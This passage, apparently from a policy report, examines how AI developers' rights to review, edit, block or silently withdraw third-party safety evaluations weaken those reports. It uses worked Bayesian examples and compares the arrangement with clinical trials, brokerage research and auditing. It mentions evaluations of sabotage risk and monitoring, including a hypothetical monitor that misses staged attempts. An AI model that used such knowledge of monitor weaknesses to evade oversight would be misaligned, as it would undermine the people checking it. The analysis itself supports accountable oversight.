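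METR's experience suggests that developers would keep much of their influence over wording even if a compulsory fund paid evaluators. METR takes no fees from developers, but its need for good relationships with them still affected what it wrote. A fund would help evaluators like Apollo that charge for their work, and would make it easier for new ones to start, but it could not give them access to unreleased models.

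A third party could also choose the evaluator, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Under the scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose, evaluators would submit bids with a plan for the assessment, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would assign the work. The committee would compare prices only among bids that met the technical and security requirements. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick its own. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation business, which might gain from such a scheme.

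If a committee assigned evaluators to developers, evaluators might lose some of the trust that gets them deep access. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access after a long series of smaller engagements, and might share far less with an evaluator it didn't know. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must, which would regularly replace the people who know a developer's systems best. Evaluators would also have a reason to please the committee, since it would decide who gets work. If the committee were close to a government, the political pressures that worry critics of the US testing centre could affect private evaluators as well.

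Minimum access terms address a problem that money can't solve, which is that a developer can use access to influence wording. If every qualified evaluator were entitled to a certain model version, amount of testing time and set of documents, a developer could not offer these as a reward for friendly wording or withhold them as a punishment. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitrator settle disputes over what an assessment needs. They would also let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

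A minimum level of access is hard to set. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge there is no tested consensus on how much protection proprietary information needs, and criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague. A precise list would be easier to enforce, but it would date quickly, and developers could treat it as all they had to provide. METR's most informative evidence about AI research at Anthropic came from extensive internal data that a general minimum would be unlikely to include. Evaluators would still depend on developers' goodwill for anything above the minimum.

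Evaluators who test models through ordinary accounts face a different risk, because the developer can close the account. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports on a review of seven major developers' policies. The review found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing, and that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The brief proposes a *safe harbour*, a developer's commitment not to suspend or sue people who test its models in good faith. Software companies already make similar commitments to security researchers. Some developers may have changed their terms since the brief came out in February 2025.

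Someone seeking instructions for a weapon can also claim to be doing research, and their activity may look the same as a researcher's in the developer's logs. A developer therefore has good reason to want some control over who qualifies, but if it decides what counts as good faith, it can still exclude a critic. An outside body could decide instead, although it would have to act quickly when an account looked dangerous. The protection would matter most to independent researchers, who don't need a developer's permission to publish. It would do little for an evaluator that needs an unreleased model, because the developer could stop inviting the evaluator without suspending anyone.

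Koivula and Tlaie also call for a protected channel for assessors to report attempts to interfere, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. This might deter explicit threats. But an evaluator that softens its own draft has no threat to report, and one that isn't hired again would find it hard to prove why.

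## How much should a reader discount a statement the developer could change or block?

A favourable statement looks the same whether the evaluator wrote it freely, softened it to keep its access, or published it after the developer had blocked two worse reports by other evaluators. A reader who suspects softening or blocking can still estimate how much to discount the statement by guessing a few numbers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps show which guesses matter most. The figures in the calculations below are invented.

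### One favourable report, or the best of three

Suppose that 20% of new models are risky in some specified way. An evaluator misses some problems and sometimes raises false alarms, so it reports favourably on 30% of the risky models and 90% of the safe ones. It publishes every report.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are risky and 60 of those get a favourable report. The other 800 are safe and 720 of those get one. That makes 780 favourable reports, of which 60 are about risky models:

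P(risky | favourable) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

A favourable report therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that the model is risky from 20% to 7.7%. An unfavourable one raises it to about 64%, since 140 of the 220 unfavourable reports are about risky models.

Now let the developer hire three such evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of one another. It blocks every unfavourable report and releases one favourable one. A risky model goes without a favourable report only if all three evaluators report unfavourably, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. A favourable report therefore appears for 65.7% of risky models. For a safe model the chance of three unfavourable reports is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so a favourable report appears for 99.9% of them:

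P(risky | one favourable report released) = (0.2 × 0.657) / (0.2 × 0.657 + 0.8 × 0.999) = 0.1314 / 0.9306 ≈ 14.1%

Even if the published report is word for word the same as before and its author did nothing wrong, it now lowers the estimated risk by about 6 percentage points instead of 12, so the reader should be about half as reassured. If the developer could pick from ten reports, the estimated risk would be 19.5%, and the reader would learn almost nothing from the published one.

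A right to block does not by itself weaken a favourable report. If the developer hired one evaluator and would have blocked an unfavourable report, favourable reports would appear for 30% of risky models and 90% of safe ones, and the risk would still fall to 7.7%. A favourable report is weaker evidence when the developer could choose it from several. A reader should therefore want to know how many evaluators the developer hired, as well as what the contract with the published one allowed. She will often have to guess, and if she thinks it equally likely that the developer hired one evaluator or picked from three, the risk is about 11%.

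The three evaluators may also make the same mistakes, for example because they ran similar tests on the same restricted version of the model. The developer then gets fewer extra chances of a favourable report, so 14.1% overstates the risk. If the evaluators always agreed, the risk would be 7.7% again.

### Softened wording

An unfavourable report disappears if the developer blocks it, but joins the favourable ones if someone softens it enough. Suppose 20 of 100 findings are unfavourable, and a quarter of those 20 end up with wording that reads as favourable. The public then sees 85 favourable texts, 5 of which (5.9%) are based on unfavourable findings.

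The other 15 unfavourable findings don't affect this figure, because they are not among the favourable texts whether the developer publishes or blocks them. An assurance that the developer blocked nothing therefore doesn't help with this problem.

The 5.9% is the share of favourable texts with something hidden, not the chance that a model is risky. In the earlier example of 1,000 models and a single evaluator, 780 reports were favourable and 220 were unfavourable. Softening a quarter of the unfavourable reports adds 55 favourable texts, 35 about risky models and 20 about safe ones. Of the resulting 835 favourable texts, 95 are about risky models, so the risk after reading one is 11.4% instead of 7.7%. If every unfavourable report were softened, all 1,000 texts would read as favourable and the risk after reading one would stay at 20%.

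The calculation is the same if the evaluator softens its own draft. In practice, though, softening is a matter of degree, and milder wording changes a reader's view less than a reversed verdict does.

Readers need not discount an unfavourable statement because the developer could change or block it, since a developer has no reason to make a report about its own model harsher. A criticism that survived the developer's review was probably at least as strong in the draft. Readers should be more careful with an editor that has the opposite interest, such as a government reporting on a rival country's model.

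### What silence gives away

A developer that blocks a report is like a seller who stays silent about a product, and two economists argued in 1981 that buyers can learn a lot from that silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100. The seller knows the exact number and may say as little as he likes, but he can't lie.

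If the seller says nothing about how many apples are in the box, buyers conclude that it holds none, because with three he could have said "at least three" and asked for a higher price. If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with his words, he does best by telling them the exact number. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller to reason this way.

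Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything that matters to their decision.

The same reasoning works for a blocked report if readers know that the evaluation took place. In the example with one evaluator, a missing report means an unfavourable one, and the risk is 64%. A developer might also block some favourable reports for innocent reasons, such as a trade secret that the evaluator could not avoid revealing. If it blocked a tenth of them, a missing report would imply a risk of about 49%, still much higher than the reader's initial 20%. A developer that expects readers to reason this way has an incentive to publish a mixed report.

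The argument depends on what buyers know. Grossman assumes they know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom writes that his buyers can, in effect, check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but doesn't explore, a model in which buyers can't verify how many pieces of information the salesman has. Readers of AI evaluations are usually in that position, because they don't know how many reports the developer received.

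Milgrom works out a case in which a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A developer with room to quote only one of three reports in a launch post is in much the same position. A reader who knows that there were three to choose from will arrive at 14.1%.

A reader should be far more suspicious if the developer could easily have published all three reports but released only one, because the other two were probably unfavourable. Taking the evaluators in a given order, the probability of one favourable and two unfavourable reports is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 for a risky model and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for a safe one. The probability that the model is risky is then about 80%. A reader who has never heard of the other two evaluators will put it at 7.7% from the same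 favourable report.

### Why the argument fails for a silent exit

A silent exit removes the knowledge that Grossman's buyers rely on, because readers don't know that anyone tested the model.

Suppose that evaluators test one model in ten, at the same rate for risky and safe models, and that the developer can withdraw silently after an unfavourable result. Of 1,000 models, evaluators test 100, and 22 of those get unfavourable results that never appear, 14 of them for risky models. The 900 untested models include 180 risky ones. In total, 922 models have no report and 194 of them are risky, so the risk for a model with no report is 21%. If the public knew which models had been tested, it could put the risk for each of the 22 at 64%. Silent withdrawal therefore removes nearly all the suspicion from those 22 models and adds a little to the other 900. A missing report is stronger evidence of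 risk when testing is more common. If evaluators tested half of all models, the risk for a model with no report would be about 28%.

The same numbers apply to a joint study. Suppose five developers join, each with a 20% chance of having a risky model, and any that receives an unfavourable finding withdraws. On average about one will leave, and each remaining model will have a 7.7% chance of being risky. A reader who takes those models as typical will assume the same risk for the rest of the industry, where it is at least 20%.

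If the engagement stayed public, as under the weaker exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the argument from silence would largely hold again. In this example, readers would put the risk for a model with a missing report at 64%, or at 49% if they allowed for innocent reasons for its absence.

A developer could also give up its right to block in a contract, whose terms outsiders can read in advance even if they can't check the findings. This works a little like a warranty in Grossman's model, where a seller who can't prove a product's quality can offer cover against something both sides can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers suspect the product if the seller offers less than full cover. Keeping the right to block is weaker evidence of a problem than a poor warranty, though, because a developer with a safe model may still worry about its secrets, whereas a seller with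 a good product loses nothing by offering full cover.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

We have assumed so far that a reader adjusts correctly as soon as she learns the terms. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that people often don't, and that advisers may change what they say when a conflict is disclosed.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both possibilities with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon students. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then gave an estimator a written suggestion.

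The experimenters paid one group of advisers for the accuracy of the estimators' guesses. They paid the other two groups more when the guesses were too high, and told the estimators about this conflict in only one of those groups. The disclosure appeared in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
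|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more than twice as much. Cain suggests that they may have raised their suggestions because they expected estimators to mark them down, or may have felt entitled to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4.00. Their errors grew significantly, while the drop in their earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

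The guesses in the disclosed group averaged almost exactly the true value of the jars, but they were less accurate because they were more scattered. Participants also tended to undervalue the coins, so some inflated suggestions were accidentally close to the truth. To deal with this problem, Cain ran a follow-up with 261 people, using real houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Each adviser kept the same estimator for four rounds and wrote the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394. As with the coins, advisers inflated their suggestions more when they disclosed the conflict.

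Readers also find it hard to ignore a figure they have been warned about. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the source wanted them to answer too high or too low, and others, more vaguely, that it "may have been trying" to sway them. Neither kind of warning had a significant effect on how far the suggestion pulled their answers. The phrase "a low risk of sabotage" may likewise influence a reader even when a footnote below it discloses the developer's approval right.

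The findings about how people used the advice probably apply to evaluators' statements better than the findings about advisers do. Like a reader who can't see the results behind an attestation, the estimators had too little information of their own to replace the advice. But the students giving advice were anonymous, earned money directly from misleading someone, and would never need to be believed again, whereas an evaluator has a reputation to protect and usually earns nothing when readers are too optimistic. An evaluator might still write a little less carefully once a footnote has warned readers about the developer's power, but the coin-jar experiment is weak evidence for that.

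Reputation may not fully protect readers either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider, and they conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Those clients were the people who used the advice. AI evaluators compete for developers' business, while the people who rely on their statements are mostly the public, so competition could instead push evaluators to favor developers.

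Some experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing was lying on purpose. A note about a developer's approval right is much less blunt, and most readers would not take it as an admission that anything is false.

### Physicians reading industry-funded trials

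*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) examined readers who were expert in the subject and could judge the quality of the evidence. Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each read three summaries, which varied in the trial's rigor and in whether they named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

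The physicians could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they still rated industry-funded trials lower than trials that named no funder. The odds of a higher rating were 37% lower for rigour, 29% lower for confidence in the results and 32% lower for willingness to prescribe the drug. Compared with NIH-funded trials, the odds of a higher rating for willingness to prescribe were about half.

Kesselheim and colleagues worried that physicians marked down even large, well-designed trials because of their funding, and thought rigour should matter more (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). But according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, downgrading a trial can be rational if faults that the reader can't see, such as withheld data or unpublished negative results, are more common in industry-funded work. It is hard to say how large the downgrade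 should be.

In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, 132 of 195 drug trials had a lead investigator with financial ties to industry. About 78% of those trials had positive results, against 52% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for who funded each trial. The gap doesn't prove that money changed the results, since companies may also seek out investigators who work on promising drugs.

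Other physicians made no significant adjustment. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The average credibility score was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference well within chance. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a trial in which general practitioners read summaries of real trials. Disclosure also had no significant effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

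The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that Kesselheim's participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. Tijdink and colleagues told the psychiatrists only that they wanted to see how psychiatrists evaluate research. Someone who comes across METR's footnote while reading about a new model is more like the psychiatrists, so the footnote may have little effect on her even if she believes in principle that developers influence reports.

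Physicians who do react to a funding disclosure may also discount the research by the wrong amount. Funding is a general reason for suspicion, but the effect of a right to block or edit depends on how many reports there were and whether the finding favors the developer. A flat discount for any developer involvement would be too small when the developer had ten reports to choose from, and it would wrongly mark down a criticism that the developer had allowed through. The Dutch psychiatrists did better on the direction of the finding, rating the negative trial 5.10 for credibility and the positive one 4.29, which is sensible in a field where negative results often go unpublished.

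## How do other professions disclose a client's right to review?

The physicians in those experiments learned who had paid for a trial, but not whether the company could have changed or stopped the article about it. Companies often write that power into the trial's protocol, the plan that researchers submit to an ethics committee before the trial starts. Ethics committees keep the protocols, so other researchers who get access to them can compare the company's powers with what readers learned. Outsiders can't do this for most AI evaluations, because the contracts are secret.

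### Clinical trials

In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (2006), the Danish version of a letter in the medical journal JAMA, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials with the articles published from them. Ethics committees in and around Copenhagen had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Under 22 of the protocols, the sponsoring company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript or a requirement that it represent the sponsor's views, according to Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). None of the articles mentioned these constraints.

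Gøtzsche and colleagues also read 44 protocols from 2004, which were too recent to have published results. The sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61% of them, and 32% had other constraints, so the practice had not declined in ten years.

The sample was small and Danish. Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*, explains that the researchers had been denied access to trial protocols in the UK. He also reports that a national drug industry body publicly attacked them and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. Another team later found much the same pattern in a larger sample.

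Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined 647 clinical trial protocols with some industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of the 456 (86%), the company could disapprove a manuscript or at least review it. Only 39 placed no constraints on the researchers, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the team could not see.

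Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count rights to disapprove separately from rights to review and comment, but they merged the two groups because the wording in the protocols was so ambiguous. The two rights are very different for a reader, yet trained researchers often could not tell from the protocol which one the company had.

For 268 trials, the team had both an agreement it could read and a published article:

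| Statement in the article about publication rights | Articles | Protocol let the company disapprove or review |
|---|---|---|
| The company had such a right | 46 | 45 (98%) |
| No constraints | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| None | 197 | 177 (90%) |
| All articles | 268 | 240 (90%) |

Someone who knew only the bottom row would have put the chance of such a right at 90%. The estimate would have stayed at 90% if the article didn't mention the subject, so readers learned nothing from silence. A statement that there were no constraints would have lowered it only to 72%, although this figure comes from just 25 articles. Some of the 18 authors who made that statement despite such a right may have done so honestly, because they might not have counted it as a constraint if the company could comment but not object.

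Companies could also influence articles without a clause restricting publication. Kasenda and colleagues found 37 articles that suggested unrestricted publication rights, including some whose protocols mentioned no agreement. In 14 of the 37, at least one author worked for a company.

Kasenda and colleagues measured the rights that companies held but did not ask the researchers whether a company had ever blocked or changed a text. The protocols are also more than twenty years old, and journals have since pressed for more openness.

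Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined 42 more recent Danish trials, approved in 2012 and 2013, and could distinguish binding from non-binding review. The sponsor could review planned publications in 30 of them. In 14 the researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments, and in 13 they had to comply. The sponsor could delay publication in 21. No consent document for the 30 trials told patients about the constraints. The team, which included Gøtzsche, used freedom-of-information requests but still had to sign confidentiality agreements, so it could publish counts but not detailed examples.

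Medical journals have rules that should prevent the omissions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) holds that readers must be able to judge whether an author's relationships matter. Under the 2024 version of ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, authors should name their sponsors and explain the sponsors' role in the design, analysis and writing, along with any restrictions on submitting the report. If there were none, they should say so. They should also state what access they had to the data. The editors advise authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to publish "independently when and where they choose", and may ask to see the agreements in confidence. In a revision, ICMJE (2026) added that research agreements should expressly give authors access to the supporting data.

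The rule against omitting the statement is the most useful part because it makes a missing statement look like a breach, but it works only if somebody notices. ICMJE (2017) acknowledged that it had no authority to monitor or enforce the use of its recommendations, so that job falls to individual journals. An editor who has seen only the manuscript can notice that a statement is missing but can't tell whether one is false.

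Institutions' descriptions of their own policies can also be more reassuring than the contracts. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish. The survey doesn't flatly contradict the protocols, many of which gave companies only a right to review. But a reader who relied on the schools' policies would not have learned how common company review was.

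### Securities research

Brokerage firms publish reports that advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. The same firm may earn fees from that company for arranging share sales or mergers, which gives it a reason to write favorably about the company. In 2003 several large Wall Street firms settled allegations that their research had served their banking business. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, now regulates these conflicts of interest.

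FINRA mainly limits a company's influence over research reports about it. Under FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a firm must prohibit the company from reviewing a draft for any purpose other than verifying facts. The stated aim is research that reflects analysts' "truly held opinions". The firm can send the company sections of a draft on conditions that FINRA carried over from an older rule, *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*. Under that rule, the sections may not contain the summary, the rating or the price target, and the firm's legal or compliance staff must first receive the complete draft. If the analyst then wants to change the rating or the target, she has to justify the change in writing and get those staff to authorise it.

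These conditions create a record of the analyst's rating before the company commented. The company may still persuade her that a figure is wrong, and the correction may lower or raise her rating, but she can't quietly soften the rating and call it a factual correction.

Rule 2241 is stricter than its predecessor in two other ways, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *WilmerHale Discusses a Bold New Regulatory Landscape for Research* (2015). Firms may no longer tell a company in advance that its rating will change, and they must bar their own investment bankers from reviewing draft reports on shares.

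FINRA doesn't list a factual review by the company among the things a research report must disclose. It does require disclosure of many conflicts of interest, including whether the firm received investment banking fees from the company in the past 12 months or intends to seek them in the next three months. Intending to seek fees is close to access dependence, because the firm only hopes for that business. An AI evaluator's equivalent would be disclosing that it hopes to test the developer's next model.

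The front page must include the disclosures or a note of where they are, so a footnote like METR's on GPT-5.6 Sol would not be enough. Each report must also give the share of companies in each rating category ("buy", "hold" and "sell") that were recent investment banking clients of the firm, so readers can see whether clients get better ratings.

FINRA also requires a firm that stops covering a company to promptly tell its customers and publish a final report with a rating. If a final report is impracticable, the firm must give its reason for stopping. An analyst who has turned pessimistic about a client therefore can't drop coverage without customers being told.

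Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*, a list of news items, includes a $2.5 million FINRA fine on Deutsche Bank in 2025 for disclosure and supervisory failures over conflicts of interest in research reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, has ended commitments that 12 firms made under the earlier settlement, partly because Rule 2241 now exists. The fine shows that someone checks compliance, but neither item shows how often companies still influence reports, for example by being less helpful to analysts who criticise them.

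The limit on company review is workable because analysts mostly use public information. American law generally stops companies from giving analysts important facts that other investors don't have, so their drafts should contain few secrets for the company to protect, while an AI evaluator's draft may contain many.

### Government auditing

Government auditors handle secrets and often have to publish their reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, sets requirements for audits of American federal, state and local government programmes. The standards treat an omitted passage differently from a disagreement with the audited body.

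Auditors who leave out confidential or sensitive information must tell readers and explain the circumstances that made the omission necessary. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and revise the remaining text if it could mislead readers. They may put the sensitive material in a separate report for people authorized to see it.

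The Yellow Book's duty to revise requires more than a statement summarizing the redactions. In the hypothetical case of the faulty monitor, an auditor would also have to rewrite the remaining text about the 50 runs so that readers don't take it as support for the developer's claim about its monitoring.

GAO regularly publishes public versions of restricted reports. In December 2018, it published a public version of its June report on information security at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. GAO said that the agency had made significant progress but still had weaknesses to fix, and left out the technical detail that would help an attacker. GAO usually explains near the start of a public version that the report omits information an agency considered sensitive, and that the objectives and methods are the same as in the original.

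Like an AI developer, the audited agency therefore often has a say in what the public sees. The difference is that Congress can obtain the full report, so an agency that called an embarrassing finding "sensitive" would hide it from the public but not from the legislators who control its budget.

Auditors give the audited body a chance to comment and include its views in the report, in full or in summary. They change the report if the comments are right and explain why if they disagree. The audited body can't hold up publication by refusing to reply, because the auditors can publish anyway and note that they received no comments. The procedure is meant to make the report fair, and it also shows readers what the audited body objected to, which METR's notes on OpenAI's reviews do not.

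It is harder to say how well the Yellow Book works than how well the rules for clinical trials work. Audit organisations that follow the Yellow Book must have an outside peer review at least every three years. A reviewer can compare the auditors' files with the report, but the files would not show an unfavourable finding that an auditor never wrote down.

### Financial audit

A company's auditor depends on that company for fees, and investors who read the audit report can't see the auditor's evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires auditors to disclose relationships that might compromise their independence. These disclosures go to the client's audit committee, the board members who hire and supervise the auditor.

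Under PCAOB Rule 3526, an accounting firm must describe in writing any relationships that "may reasonably be thought to bear on" its independence before it accepts a new client, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves Revised Rule for Auditor Communications to Audit Committees About Independence* (2008). It must also discuss their potential effects with the client's audit committee. The firm must repeat this at least once a year, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Staff Provides Guidance on Audit Committee Communications*. Disclosure before the work begins lets the committee choose another auditor, whereas someone who reads about a conflict in a published report can only decide how far to trust the report.

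The PCAOB can also check whether firms comply. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) reports that inspections had found a number of deficiencies in these communications. The PCAOB responded with guidance for firms that have broken an independence rule but believe, with the committee's agreement, that they can continue the audit. *Audit Committees* (2019), a post on a corporate law blog, reports that under this guidance the firm has to summarise for the committee every violation that existed during the year. Rule 3526 does not require the firm to tell investors about these violations.

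An AI evaluator could copy this arrangement only if it chose a different audience. An audit committee has a legal duty to the company's shareholders, who are the main readers of the audit report. The people who rely on an AI evaluator's attestation include users and governments, and a developer's board has no such duty to them.

Auditors also keep the client's claims apart from their own. At the end of an audit, the client's senior managers sign a letter taking responsibility for the financial statements and confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know of. The auditor can't use the letter as a substitute for testing, and can't give an unqualified opinion, the standard favourable verdict, if the managers refuse to sign.

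A letter like this, signed by a named OpenAI executive, would have settled who supplied the phrase "no direct training pressure" in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Audit letters normally stay private, but METR would have had to publish this one.

### What AI evaluators could adopt

The easiest practices to adopt need only the developer's agreement. An evaluator could print the developer's objections alongside its own replies, as government auditors do, and rewrite any passage that a redaction has made misleading. It could also state on the first page whether the developer had any power over the text and, if so, what power, so that readers don't have to guess.

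Evaluators could partly copy FINRA's practice of showing the company facts without the verdict. METR came close in its Frontier Risk Report, when the four companies approved individual non-public facts before they saw the public text. But in AI evaluation the verdict itself can be secret. For example, "the monitor misses a third of staged attempts" is a conclusion, but an attacker could also learn from it how good the monitor is, so a developer would reasonably want to see it before publication. The evaluator could still write down its verdict before the developer sees it and record the reason for any later change. UK AISI already writes draft reports before it tests a model, though not for this purpose.

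A record like this is more convincing if someone can demand to see it. FINRA and the PCAOB can inspect the firms they oversee, but no similar body can make METR or Apollo hand over their drafts. Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer modelled on the PCAOB. Until one exists, an evaluator could let another evaluator examine its files, as government auditors do, if its confidentiality agreements allow it.

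Signed representations are also easy to copy, but they get much of their force from the law. American law forbids a listed company's executives to mislead its auditor and lets shareholders sue over false financial statements. A developer that misled an AI evaluator might damage its own reputation and could break other laws, but it would not face the same established liability. A signature would still make it harder for the developer to blame a misunderstanding.

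Other protections depend on standards that took accountants decades to develop. An auditor can give an unqualified, qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one. Each has a defined meaning, so a client that presses for gentler wording has few intermediate options to ask for. AI evaluators have no shared definitions for phrases such as "low", "very low" or "not adequately shown to be low" risk, so a developer can ask for a small change in wording that makes a large difference to readers.

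Rules against silent exits work because the relationship is already public. Investors know which analysts cover a company and which firm audits it. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements, and the former auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. AI evaluators could gain some of this protection by announcing each engagement at the start, as METR did with its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument. But unlike a listed company, which must be audited, a developer can still decline to be tested.

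Clinical trials may be the closest comparison for AI evaluation today. Researchers depend on companies for drugs, money and data, the contracts are usually private, and the body that writes the disclosure rules can't enforce them. Kasenda and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the articles they checked did not mention the publication agreement. METR has done much better in its recent reports, but readers know this only because METR chose to tell them. AI evaluators' contracts have no archive like those ethics committees keep, and no journal editor can ask to see the contract before an evaluator publishes a statement on its own website.

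## What do current standards, company commitments and laws require?

Without journal editors to require it, any pressure on AI evaluators to disclose a developer's powers over their reports has to come from evaluators' own standards, developers' promises, or the law. All three have grown quickly since the middle of 2025, but they deal mostly with what a developer may remove from a report and hardly at all with whether readers must be told that it had that power.

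### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each report. The standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a Forum member that helped write the standard, follows the same outline when describing its own practice.

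Section 2.2 of the standard requires that the "system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The provider, usually the developer, could meet this condition and still have the right to approve the evaluator's text. OpenAI could block METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't run METR or pay for the work. Section 2.4 also requires the evaluator to have disclosed "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator could list every grant, shareholding and job offer there without mentioning that the developer had approved the text.

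Analytic autonomy has more to do with the published text. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, keeps control of its analysis and write-up but lets developers see drafts and request some redactions, so it understands the standard to allow both.

The standard seems to allow wider powers too. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites METR's Frontier Risk Report as an early example of AEF-1 in use. That study's terms let developers redact broadly and withdraw without public notice. METR explained these terms in full, but a reader who knows only that an evaluator followed AEF-1 can't conclude that the developer's redaction rights were narrow or that no developer withdrew.

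Most public criticism of AEF-1 has been about conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. This misses anyone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

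Two of Bak-Coleman's examples come from METR. One evaluator on its November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his old job. Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks under the general duty to disclose. The checklist is the weaker part of the standard, but it is the part a busy reader will look at.

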